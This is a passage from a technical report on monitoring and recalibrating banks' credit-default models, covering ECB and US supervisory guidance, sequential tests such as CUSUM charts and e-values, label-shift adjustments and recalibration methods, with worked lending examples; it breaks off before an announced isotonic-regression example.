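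The ECB revised its guide to internal models in July 2025 and clarified its expectations for machine-learning techniques (ECB, 2025). Zanders' *ECB's Revised Guide to Internal Models* (2025) reports that the guide treats 2008 to 2018 as the reference period for the long-run average, and that a bank must justify using a lower figure. This stops a bank from calibrating only to good recent years. PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) explains that the guide adds no obligations to those in law, and that departing from it should not by itself lead to supervisory action.

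Banks can now also correct a failed model sooner. In March 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would assess changes to credit-risk models after banks introduce them instead of before. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026), from 1 October a bank may introduce a material change shortly after submitting a complete application if its internal control function confirms that the new model meets the rules.

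US guidance is broader and much less specific. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance. It recommends "outcomes analysis" (comparing a model's outputs with what happened) and continued monitoring as products, customers and markets change. If errors keep exceeding the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance does not specify a statistical test for calibration or set any thresholds.

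The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical models and machine learning, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. When the three regulators issued the guidance, one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

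US banks therefore largely decide for themselves how to balance false alarms against missed failures. Two banks with the same model and the same excess of defaults could set different thresholds, and only one might recalibrate.

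## Continuous monitoring with a controlled rate of false alarms

Each time a lender repeats a test of its PDs, the chance of having had at least one false alarm grows. If the PDs are correct and every monthly test has a 5% false-alarm rate, that chance is 46% within a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 84% within three years (1 − 0.95³⁶). Xu got almost the same result in simulations where a model's true calibration slope never changed: all 36 monthly 95% intervals contained the true slope in only 14% to 18% of runs.

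Testing all the outcomes so far, instead of only the latest month's, slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that a p-value is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so checking the results along the way invalidates it. A lender that plans exactly 36 tests can run each one at a significance level of 5%/36, or about 0.14%, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5% or less. But each test is then more likely to miss a real error, and the 5% limit no longer holds if the lender continues testing after the 36th test.

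### The calibration CUSUM chart

Cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts have been a standard tool of factory quality control since the 1950s. They add up small pieces of evidence until the total is too large to put down to chance. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapted the chart to predicted probabilities. In lending it would work as follows:

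1. The lender chooses an error that it wants to detect quickly, such as true odds of default that are twice the predicted odds. It can choose a shift in level, a change in spread, or both, which correspond to the calibration intercept and slope.
2. Each month t, it calculates W_t, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability of that month's outcomes if the chosen error is present, divided by their probability if the PDs are correct.
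3. It updates the running total, S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t), which starts at zero.
4. It compares S_t with a control limit, and the chart signals if S_t is higher.

Suppose that 1,000 loans with a PD of 2% reach the end of their outcome window each month, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 3%. If 28 of them default, the likelihood ratio is

(0.03 / 0.02)²⁸ × (0.97 / 0.98)⁹⁷² = 3.99

and W_t is its natural logarithm, 1.38. In this example, 25 or more defaults raise the total and 24 or fewer lower it. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long run of good months does not offset the evidence from later bad ones.

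The control limit comes from simulation. Each month, a computer draws thousands of sets of outcomes, assuming the PDs are correct, and updates a simulated total for each set. For a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the limit is the value that only 0.5% of the simulated totals exceed. The computer then discards the totals above the limit, since a real chart would already have signalled, and continues with the rest. The risk of a false alarm therefore stays at about 0.5% a month even as the number of loans and their PDs change.

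At that rate, charts for calibrated predictions gave a false alarm after 205 to 234 steps on average. When Franck and colleagues doubled or halved the odds or the log-odds, the charts signalled after 14 to 43 steps. Each step had only one to four predictions on average, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so these delays can't be read as months of lending.

The chart limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, so one will still occur eventually. If that chance is 0.5% a month, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years is 26%.

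It also matters which calibration error a chart is designed to detect. Franck and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any birds or planes, then introduced both after 3,500 images. A chart for predictions that are too spread out signalled 33 images later. One for odds that are too low also detected the change, but charts for the opposite errors never did. A lender that doesn't know which way its PDs will drift therefore needs several charts. Franck and colleagues also advise finding the cause of a signal before recalibrating.

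### E-values and the threshold of 20

E-values can limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The likelihood ratio above is an e-value. Each default multiplies it by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and each repayment by 0.97/0.98, or 0.9898. If the PD of 2% is correct, the expected factor for one loan is

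0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.9898 = 1

If the true default rate is below 2%, the expected factor is less than 1, so the test covers the one-sided hypothesis that the PD is not too low.

The usual interpretation is that a sceptic starts with $1 and bets all of it against the PDs every month, so the product of the monthly factors is the sceptic's money. If the PDs are correct, the bets are fair, and no rule for when to stop can make the expected amount more than $1. If the sceptic stops on reaching $20, the expected amount is at least 20 times the chance of getting there, so that chance can't exceed 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939. A lender that signals when the product reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

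With 28 defaults every month, the product is 4 after one month, 16 after two and 64 after three, so the lender signals in the third month. An ordinary 5% binomial test would have been close to rejecting the PD after the first month. The method takes longer because it controls the rate of false alarms even when the lender checks every month.

A product that always starts from the same date can become very slow after a good period, as this example shows.

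| Month | Defaults | Monthly factor | Product since month 1 | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.06 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 3.99 | 0.012 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 28 | 3.99 | 0.047 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 28 | 3.99 | 0.19 | 4.15 |

After three bad months, the product is still below 1 because the sceptic lost almost everything in the first three months of monitoring. Those early months don't affect the CUSUM total, but the chance that CUSUM will ever give a false alarm isn't limited to 5%.

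The speed of detection also depends on the alternative, here 3%. If the true default rate is 3%, the product grows about ninefold in a typical month, but if the rate is 2.5%, it grows by only 15%. A lender can run separate products against several alternatives and average them, because the average of e-values is also an e-value, even when they depend on each other. For example, the average of a product that tests for 3% and one that tests for 1% can detect errors in both directions, and it is at least 20 once either product reaches 40.

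### Learning the alternative from the data

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) estimates the alternative from past errors and updates it as new outcomes arrive, instead of fixing it in advance. The 5% guarantee still holds, because each bet uses only earlier data. The paper tests weather forecasts for 22 German stations by recording where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forecasts are calibrated, these positions, called probability integral transform (PIT) values, are spread evenly over that scale.

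For wind-speed forecasts at Schwerin, the product passed 10 million by the end of 2011, then fell close to zero by the end of the test period in 2014. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed at the end of 2011, so the errors nearly cancelled over the whole period and a single test at the end would have missed them. A lender whose PDs were too high for three years and too low for the next three could likewise miss both errors by testing all six years together.

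*A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to credit. The result of the ordinary Hosmer–Lemeshow test depends on how the analyst groups the predictions. Henzi, Puke and colleagues replace the groups with an isotonic regression, which estimates the true default rate at each PD from one half of the test data. They then multiply the per-loan factors (1.5 and 0.9898 in the example above) over the other half, using the estimated rate as the alternative. They average the result over 10,000 random splits to reduce the effect of chance.

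The data covered 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan in 2005, of whom 22% defaulted. Henzi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 of them, used another 12,000 for recalibration and tested on the remaining 6,000.

| Predictions | E-value | P-values from 80 versions of the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.0 × 10²⁸ | All 0.00 |
| After isotonic recalibration | 20.04 | 0.00 to 0.91 |
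| After averaging 100 isotonic recalibrations | 6.14 | 0.00 to 0.53 |

Both tests clearly showed that the logistic regression was miscalibrated. For the recalibrated predictions, the ordinary test could give almost any answer, depending on the grouping the analyst chose. The e-value of 20.04 is also borderline, since other sets of random splits gave values from about 16 to 27, but these results varied much less than those of the ordinary test. Henzi and colleagues split the customers at random, so the application concerns a model's initial calibration, not its loss of calibration over time.

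In simulations, the new test also detected real errors less often than the ordinary test. When the predictions were correct, it rejected them at most 1% of the time, although the limit was 5%. As applied, it tests one fixed sample, but Henzi and colleagues show that the same product remains valid for loans in date order, as long as each alternative uses only earlier outcomes. A lender could therefore run the test continuously, but Henzi and colleagues left how reliably that version detects errors to later research.

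### PITMonitor and unknown starting dates

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposed PITMonitor, which allows for a change at any date. It ranks each new PIT among the earlier ones. If calibration has not changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets instead that new ranks will keep falling where past ranks have clustered.

To cover every possible starting date, Farran divides the initial $1 among a series of bets, one starting at each step. The bet that starts at step t receives 1/(t(t + 1)) of the dollar, so the first three receive 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. All the shares add up to $1, which means the threshold of 20 still limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 5%.

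Dividing the bet in the same way would help the lender in the loan example. Suppose there are exactly 20 defaults each month for 36 months, then 30 each month. The product that started in month 1 needs another 33 months to reach a value of 20, whereas the divided bet needs only five.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams for each of three kinds of change. Each stream had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. ADWIN, an established method that compares older and newer data, was the strongest competitor.

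| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| False alarms before the change | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Average delay, sudden change | 77 observations | 27 |
| Average delay, gradual change | 189 observations | 27 |
| Average delay, change that began in part of the data and spread | 1,919 observations | 115 |

Each monitor stopped at its first alarm, so PITMonitor missed a change only when it had already given a false alarm. ADWIN did better on every measure here, but its low false-alarm rate was measured over 2,500 observations, and it has no guarantee for indefinite monitoring. The long delay in detecting the spreading change is a concern for lenders because new risks often begin in one group of borrowers.

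Unlike the other tests, PITMonitor detects only changes in calibration. It would not detect a model whose PDs were always half the true rates, but it could raise an alarm when calibration improved. Farran's streams also had continuous outcomes, whereas loan outcomes are binary. If a loan with a PD of 2% is repaid, the PIT is only known to lie between 0 and 0.98, and the method must pick the exact value at random. Most loans would therefore add little information, and detecting a change could take many more observations than in Farran's streams.

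### Shared shocks and overlapping outcome windows

The tests of PDs above assume that, given the past, each month's loans default independently and at the predicted rates. Economic shocks break this assumption, as they do for one-off tests. Suppose the default rate for all 1,000 loans is 1.1% in half the months and 2.9% in the other half. The average is 2%, as predicted, but the expected monthly factor is about 49 instead of 1, so the threshold of 20 no longer limits false alarms to 5%. With 29 defaults a month, the product passes 20 in two months. The control limits of the CUSUM chart have the same weakness because they come from simulations of independent outcomes.

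Overlapping outcome windows cause a separate problem. With a 12-month window, the lender learns the full outcomes of its January loans the following January. By then, the February loans are 11 months into their own window, and the lender may already know that many have defaulted. The February factor had an expected value of 1 when the lender made those loans, but no longer does. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) confirms that the simple product fails for forecasts more than one period ahead, and describes two remedies, changing the stopping rule or changing the e-values.

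Arnold and colleagues give a version of each. To change the stopping rule, the lender keeps 12 products, one for all January loans, one for all February loans and so on, so that windows within a product don't overlap. It then averages the highest value each product has reached. The threshold rises from 20 to 135, a factor of e × ln 12, or 6.75. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, explain why the average needs a correction. Each product is valid for someone who sees only that product's outcomes, but the lender sees all 12 and can use that information to decide when to stop.

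The correction greatly delays the alarm. If every monthly group of 1,000 loans has 28 defaults, the average passes 135 only with the 41st group, compared with the third for the simple product. Changing the e-values would delay it even more here. That method multiplies the average by the smallest factor a pending group could produce, which is 0.000035 for a group with no defaults, so the average would have to reach about 570,000.

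### Xu's mortgage monitors

Predicting an event within the coming month avoids overlapping windows. Xu's monitors do this, and one of them also removes shocks that multiply every borrower's odds by the same amount. Because the event is early repayment (prepayment) rather than default, the study doesn't measure how quickly default models lose calibration, but lenders could adapt the monitoring method it tests.

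Xu's central idea is to take the number of events in a month as given and ask which loans had them. Suppose a model gives two loans event probabilities of 2% and 10%, and exactly one has the event. If the probabilities are right, the chance that it was the riskier loan is 49/58, or 84%. If a fall in interest rates doubles both loans' odds, the chance is still 84%, because the doubling cancels. But if the calibration slope is 0.5 instead of 1, it falls to 70%. In general, if m loans have the event, the probability that they are the particular set S is

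P(S | m events) = exp(β × Σ θᵢ) / Z_m(β)

Here β is the calibration slope, θᵢ is a loan's predicted log-odds, the sum covers the loans in S, and Z_m(β) adds up the same expression over every possible set of m loans. The formula no longer depends on the intercept.

Xu built three monitors:

- The slope product multiplies monthly likelihood ratios based on this formula to test whether the slope has fallen below a set boundary. It signals at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm under the model's assumptions.
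- The level monitor uses the number of events. It tests whether the intercept has moved more than 0.10 from zero, a change of about 10% in the odds, and adds together products that start in every month. It also signals at 20.
- The slope-change monitor calculates a range of plausible slopes from each starting month onwards, and signals when no single slope lies in all the ranges. It guarantees only an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm, although in simulations of the 116-month test period it gave one in about 2% to 4% of runs.

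The data were 1.3 million Freddie Mac loans made from 1999 to 2024, with monthly records up to 2025. Xu used 2004 to 2015 for development and held out January 2016 to August 2025 for testing. Xu refitted a "maintained" gradient boosting model every January on the previous ten years and left a "frozen" one as it was in 2015.

Xu tested how much of the change in AUC came from the slope by keeping each month's loans and number of prepayments but redrawing which loans had prepaid, using one fixed slope. For the maintained model, this reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUC in the development period (95% interval 57% to 100%) and 70% in the holdout (48% to 100%). Most of the variation in AUC therefore didn't require a change in the slope. For the frozen model in the holdout, AUC varied 2.7 times as much with the redrawn prepayments as with the real ones, so these percentages don't reliably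 separate the causes for every model.

In the holdout, the level monitor first signalled in January 2018 for both models, so annual refitting had not kept the level within tolerance. The slope product never signalled for either model. The slope-change monitor detected a downward change in the frozen model's slope in April 2018. In a supplementary run, it also detected an upward change in the maintained model's slope in August 2019. The upward signal is doubtful, because the average fitted slope was lower after that date (0.927) than before it (0.954).

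The preregistered results are mixed. Xu had predicted a slope alarm for frozen models and none for the maintained one. In the main comparison, this held in development but not in the holdout, where the preregistered slope monitor did not signal for the frozen model. Xu made the slope product the main one-sided test only after seeing the panel results. The preregistered monitor was also slow, taking a median of 45 months to signal in simulations of a large fall in the slope, compared with 16 for a CUSUM of the scores. But the CUSUM also signalled in 81% of runs where only the level had changed, while the slope monitor never did.

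The slope monitor ignores the level, which is an advantage but also a serious limitation for lenders. In the LendingClub audit, a single shift in level removed most of the calibration error, and a slope monitor would not react to such a shift. The level monitor would react, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared shocks. In Xu's simulations with these shocks, it signalled in 64% to 100% of runs, compared with 5% to 7% for the preregistered slope monitor.

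Defaults are also much rarer than prepayments. About 1.5% of the mortgages in the development data prepaid each month, or 300 in a portfolio of 20,000. If 2% of borrowers default in a year, the same portfolio has about 33 defaults a month. In Xu's simulations, showing that a true slope of 0.90 was below 1 took a median of four months with 20,000 loans and 26 months with 2,000. Because defaults are about a ninth as common, detecting the same slope in a default model with 20,000 loans would probably take closer to 26 months than to four.

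## Recalibrating to an estimated default rate before outcomes are known

A lender's loans are a year or more old by the time monitoring shows that their PDs were wrong. Meanwhile, the lender has to price new applications, and it often has an estimate of the default rate to expect. For instance, its economists may forecast that 8.7% of new borrowers will default, while its model predicts 6.3%.

Tasche's 2025 paper treats this as a problem in its own right. The lender knows the features and outcomes of its past loans, the features of its new applicants, and an estimate q of the new default rate. It doesn't know which applicants will default. It needs a function T that turns each old PD into a new one so that, across the new applicants,

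average of T(PD) = q

Recalibrating with a function T of the old PD alone relies on the strong assumption that the old PD still contains all the information about default risk in the features. If self-employed borrowers have become riskier than salaried borrowers with the same PD, no choice of T can correct both groups.

### Many adjustments with the same average

Matching the estimated default rate gives only one equation, which can't determine how to adjust every PD. The table shows four adjustments to the example portfolio, in which 40% of the loans have a PD of 2%, 30% have a PD of 5%, 20% have a PD of 10% and 10% have a PD of 20%. The implied AUC in each row is the AUC that the model would have if that row's PDs were correct, so the lender can calculate it before outcomes are known.

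| Adjustment | Safest loans | Next | Next | Riskiest loans | Average PD | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 6.3% | 0.726 |
| Multiply every PD by 1.38 | 2.8% | 6.9% | 13.8% | 27.6% | 8.7% | 0.732 |
| Multiply the odds by 1.45 | 2.9% | 7.1% | 13.9% | 26.6% | 8.7% | 0.725 |
| Add 2.4 percentage points | 4.4% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 22.4% | 8.7% | 0.668 |
| Give everyone the average | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.5 |

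All four match the forecast exactly, but the PD of the safest loans ranges from 2.8% to 8.7%. To choose between them, the lender has to assume something about how default risk has changed.

### The label-shift formula

Bayes' theorem gives the odds of default for a borrower with features x:

odds(default | x) = [P(x | default) / P(x | repayment)] × [p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the default rate in the training data. Label shift leaves the first bracket unchanged, so only the second changes when the default rate moves from p to q. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives

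new odds = old odds × k, where k = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log k

Every borrower's log-odds therefore rise by the same constant. Converted back into a probability, the formula is

new PD = k × PD / (1 − PD + k × PD)

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) derived the formula for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, and described it as already well known. They were considering studies that deliberately include as many sick people as healthy ones. A lender does the same when it drops repaid loans at random to balance its training data. If nothing else has changed, label shift then holds by construction, and the formula restores the true level of the PDs.

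The older alternative is proportional scaling, which multiplies every PD by q/p. Shoeibi and colleagues reported default rates of 15.6% for LendingClub's 2013 loans and 23.28% for its 2016 loans. With these rates as p and q, the odds multiplier k is 1.64, which adds 0.496 to the log-odds, and the proportional scaling factor is 1.49.

| Old PD | Label-shift formula | Proportional scaling |
|---|---|---|
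| 2% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| 15.6% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| 40% | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| 70% | 79.3% | 104.5% |

The choice matters mainly for the riskiest loans, because scaling pushes any PD above 67% past 100%. Tasche's "capped scaling" sets those PDs to 100% and raises the multiplier slightly to restore the average, but this treats some borrowers as certain to default. According to Tasche, the label-shift formula is popular in credit risk because it avoids this problem.

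Both methods depend on the target default rate being correct. If unfinished loans inflated LendingClub's 2016 default rate and the true rate was 18.9%, a predicted probability of default of 10% should have been adjusted to 12.3% rather than 15.4%.

### When the mix of applicants has changed too

The factors k and q/p compare the new default rate with the old one and don't account for any change in risk that the PDs already reflect. In the credit-score band described earlier, a change in income types alone had already raised the average PD to the correct 7%. The label-shift formula therefore overshot to 11.7%, and multiplying by 7/4 would give 12.25%.

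The formula can also miss the target rate when the mix of applicants hasn't changed. It assumes label shift, under which a higher default rate would come with more applicants who resemble past defaulters. In the example portfolio the mix stayed the same, so the formula produces an average of 8.5% instead of 8.7%.

A lender should therefore compare its forecast with the average PD of the new applicants before adjusting their PDs. Multiplying each PD by the ratio of the forecast to that average makes the new average match the forecast, unless some PDs would exceed 100%. Adding a constant to the log-odds can also match the forecast, if the lender solves for the constant instead of calculating it from p and q. The LendingClub audit solved for its constant, using outcomes that were already known.

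Solving for the constant is the right correction under factorizable joint shift, where the new frequency of each combination of features and outcome equals its old frequency multiplied by one factor that depends only on the features and another that depends only on the outcome. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) shows that any such change amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, a recession might multiply everyone's odds of default by about the same factor, after which the lender approves fewer applicants with high card balances. In the credit-score band, the constant would correctly be zero.

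Covariate shift with posterior drift is a looser assumption, because T can be any strictly increasing function. Tasche uses a version with two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

When a is 1, this is the constant shift. A value below 1 moves the PDs closer together, and a value above 1 spreads them out. The target rate gives only one equation, so the lender needs another to find both numbers. Tasche's quasi moment matching adds the requirement that the implied AUC of the new PDs equal the AUC on the training data. The two equations may have no solution, or more than one.

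Another version of quasi moment matching uses the AUC and assumes that the trade-off between catching defaulters and wrongly flagging non-defaulters has the shape it would have if both groups' scores were bell-shaped with equal spread. The PD then depends on the target rate, the AUC and the borrower's position among non-defaulters. With a target of 5% and an AUC of 0.80, a borrower at the non-defaulters' median gets a PD of about 2.5%, and one riskier than 95% of non-defaulters gets about 16%. The lender doesn't yet know who the non-defaulters are, so it first uses each borrower's position among all new applicants, then refines the positions over several rounds.

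### Bank capital in Tasche's example

Tasche tested eight methods on an artificial rating system with 17 grades. The default rate among past borrowers was 1%, and the target for new borrowers was 5%. The table shows six of the methods.

| Method | Average PD | Implied AUC | Average square root of PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers, no adjustment | 1.0% | 0.802 | 0.084 |
| Capped scaling | 5.0% | 0.950 | 0.132 |
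| Label-shift formula | 6.0% | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 5.0% | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Matching the AUC, Platt scaling | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.179 |
| Matching the AUC, standard curve shape | 4.9% | 0.799 | 0.191 |
| Matching the AUC, a and b on the log-odds | 5.0% | 0.803 | 0.192 |

The last column uses a square root as a proxy for required bank capital, which under the Basel rules generally rises with the PD, but less and less steeply. If a bank has two loans with PDs of 5%, the average square root is 0.224. If the PDs are 1% and 9%, the average PD is the same but the average square root is only 0.2. A method that spreads out the PDs more, with the same average, therefore makes the bank appear to need less capital.

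If capital were proportional to the square root of PD, the last method in the table would require 35% more capital than factorizable joint shift for the same average PD. Real capital formulas would give different percentages. Without any restriction on T, the average square root of PD could range from 0.05 (if 5% of borrowers have a PD of 100% and the rest have a PD of zero) to 0.224 (if every borrower has a PD of 5%).

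Under factorizable joint shift, the implied AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.93 because the new borrowers' scores are about 1.8 times as spread out as the old ones. If the link between score and relative risk has not changed, the model now separates borrowers far better. Tasche considers it more prudent to assume that the AUC has stayed the same, partly because the default rate itself does not affect the AUC.

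The evidence for a constant AUC is mixed. In the LendingClub audit, the AUC changed by less than 0.02 between 2013 and 2016. But the AUC also depends on the mix of borrowers, and Tasche's example has no outcomes to show which PDs were right. The method is conservative only for capital. It gives the riskiest borrowers lower PDs than a constant shift would, so a lender that used it for pricing could undercharge them.

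### Estimating the new rate from applicants' features

So far the lender has had its estimate of q from elsewhere. Under label shift, it can calculate q from the features of the new applicants. Saerens and colleagues proposed an expectation-maximization method, which alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current estimate of the default rate, starting with the old rate, calculate every new applicant's PD with the label-shift formula.
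2. Average those PDs to get the next estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

In the same credit-score band, salaried borrowers have a PD of 2% and irregular earners 12%. If the share of irregular earners rises from 20% to 25%, the estimate goes from 4% to 4.5%, then 5.0%, then 5.6%, and after dozens of rounds it settles at the 16% calculated earlier.

In tests by Saerens and colleagues on artificial data, five rounds were always enough, because the classes were much easier to tell apart. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of both classes and applied it to samples with other proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for the established method of the time, which was based on counting predictions.

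Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed that counting approach further as black-box shift estimation. The lender flags applicants as likely defaulters by any fixed rule. If the rule flags a share f₁ of past defaulters, f₀ of past non-defaulters and s of new applicants, then under label shift s = f₁q + f₀(1 − q), so

q = (s − f₀) / (f₁ − f₀)

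Flagging irregular earners gives (0.25 − 0.183) / (0.6 − 0.183), or 16% again. The method needs past examples of both outcomes and a rule that flags defaulters and non-defaulters at different rates, but it works even if the model's PDs are badly calibrated. Expectation-maximization needs PDs that were reasonably accurate for the training period. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes both approaches as state of the art.

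Both are fragile in lending because features predict default weakly. In the income example, one extra percentage point of irregular earners raises the estimated default rate by 2.4 points. Suppose scores are bell-shaped and the AUC is 0.65, about what the LendingClub models achieved. Even the best rule then flags a share of defaulters only about 21 points higher than the share of non-defaulters it flags, so an error in s becomes an error almost five times as large in q. With 10,000 applicants, chance alone gives the estimated default rate a margin of error of more than 4 points.

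A larger sample doesn't help if label shift is the wrong assumption. In *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, Tasche (2017) proves that under label shift, expectation-maximization and the counting method both give the right answer with unlimited data. He stresses that this guarantee doesn't extend to every other kind of shift.

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, measured the error in estimates of the share of positive reviews on Amazon. When only that share changed, by 50 points, expectation-maximization, which corrects for label shift, missed it by 2 to 3 points on average, while averaging the model's predicted probabilities missed by 16. Expectation-maximization was the less accurate method when the products changed instead. When they trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, with half the reviews positive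 in both, it missed by 20 points and averaging missed by 6.5.

Both estimators fail completely under concept shift. Suppose irregular earners still make up 20% of the band but their default rate has risen from 12% to 27%, so that 7% of the band defaults. Expectation-maximization starts at 4%, averages the PDs, gets 4% and stops. The counting formula gives (0.2 − 0.183) / (0.6 − 0.183), which is also 4%. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, the distribution of predictions stays the same only if the default rate does. Both methods rely on this, so they return the old default rate when the mix of borrowers is unchanged.

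These methods can even move the estimate in the wrong direction when a lender tightens its standards just as risk rises, which lenders often do. If the lender in this example cuts the share of irregular earners from 20% to 19%, the estimated default rate falls to 1.6%, while the actual rate is about 6.8%. González and colleagues knew of no estimator designed to handle concept shift, and the features alone don't contain the information such an estimator would need.

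### Early arrears and economic forecasts

A lender can estimate a recent vintage's eventual default rate by scaling up its defaults so far, based on the pattern in older vintages. If 24% of the seven-year defaults in past vintages occurred within two years, a vintage with 1.2% defaults after two years would be projected to reach 5% by year seven. Insurers call this method the chain ladder.

The weakness of this method is that it assumes defaults arrive at the usual speed. In an example from *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026), a vintage whose defaults arrive 30% faster looks 19% riskier over seven years than it is. A lender could therefore mistake earlier defaults for more defaults. Estimating each vintage's speed separately rarely helped in the paper's tests.

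Long-run default rates for young Freddie Mac mortgage vintages were estimated at the end of each year from 2006 to 2018, using only outcomes up to that date. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the true rate. The hazard model uses a loan's age, its features and the economy to estimate its chance of defaulting in each month of its life.

| Method | 2006–2012 | 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
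| Count only the defaults so far | 68% | 55% |
| Scale up for the age of the vintage | 59% | 35% |
| Hazard model, with recent economic conditions held constant | 51% | 17% |
| Hazard model, with the economic conditions that followed | 15% | 14% |

Scaling up for loan age helped much more in the calmer years than in the crisis. In a preregistered test on 1.4 million US small-business loans, Yin and colleagues found that correcting for age cut the error in classifiers' predicted default rates by 73%. The models used for comparison, however, treated every loan that had not yet defaulted as safe.

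The last two rows show what an economic forecast could add. Knowing future economic conditions would have reduced the crisis error from 51% to 15%, but would have made little difference after 2012. However, forecasts are most likely to be wrong when the economy is changing fastest.

All these errors are for loans already made. To use such an estimate for new applicants, a lender must also assume that the applicants resemble the borrowers in the young vintages, or adjust for differences in their features.

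### What a lender can check, and when

| Assumption | Before any outcomes | Once outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of applicants has not changed | The lender can check this within days | No further check needed |
| Label shift | The lender can rule it out but not confirm it | Compare the features of new and past defaulters, and of new and past non-defaulters |
| The AUC has not changed | No check | Calculate the AUC for the finished vintage |
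| A higher old PD still means higher risk | No check | Compare default rates across PD bands |
| Defaults arrive at the usual speed | No check | Follow vintages to the end of their windows |
| The estimated default rate is right | No check | Partly from early arrears, fully when the window ends |

Label shift can be checked because it requires the old and new applicants to be mixtures of the same two groups, past defaulters and past non-defaulters, as *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) sets out. In the credit-score band, 18.3% of non-defaulters and 60% of defaulters earned irregularly, so at least 18.3% of any mixture must have irregular earnings. If the share among new applicants falls to 15%, the counting formula gives a negative default rate, and label shift must be false.

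Tasche's example fails the same check. Past non-defaulters had an average score of 6.4 and past defaulters 8.8, but the new borrowers averaged 4.8, which is lower than either group. The check is stricter with many features, because one default rate has to fit all of them. If income type implies a rate of 16% and card balances imply 5%, the lender should not use the label-shift formula. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the formula applies, because an unchanged mix of borrowers always passes, even if their default risk has changed.

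Early arrears offer the first direct evidence of how the adjustment should vary across borrowers. Suppose 0.5% of the safest band and 4% of the riskiest used to be 30 days behind four months after their loans began, and the figures are now 0.8% and 6.3%. The odds have risen about 1.6-fold in both bands, which supports a constant shift in the log-odds. If arrears had risen only in the safest band, the PDs would need to move closer together, and a constant shift would lead the lender to overcharge its riskiest borrowers.

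## Recalibrating and retraining on new outcomes

When a vintage's outcome window ends, the lender can measure how default risk has changed instead of assuming it. It can then recalibrate the old model or retrain it on newer loans. Recalibration needs little data and barely affects the ranking of borrowers. Retraining can improve the ranking, but it needs more data, and the lender has to validate the new model.

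### Intercept, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The simplest correction again adds a constant to every borrower's log-odds, but the lender now chooses the constant so that the PDs add up to the number of defaults that occurred. In the example portfolio, this brings all four PDs within about 0.6 percentage points of the actual default rates.

Platt scaling, also called sigmoid scaling, fits a slope as well:

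new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

These are the calibration intercept and slope, so a lender that has measured them already has the correction. The ranking stays the same as long as b is positive. But the slope is harder to estimate than the intercept. With the 100 defaults in the example portfolio, the slope's standard error is about 0.13. If the true slope is 0.95, leaving it at 1 gives an error of 0.05, and estimating it typically gives a larger one. A small lender may therefore do better by adjusting only the intercept.

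Isotonic regression assumes only that the default rate never falls as the old PD rises. It works as follows:

1. Sort the loans by their old PDs, and use each loan's outcome (0 or 1) as its first estimate.
2. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, merge the two and give both their average.
3. Repeat, merging whole groups where necessary, until the estimates never fall.

Here are the steps for eight invented loans.

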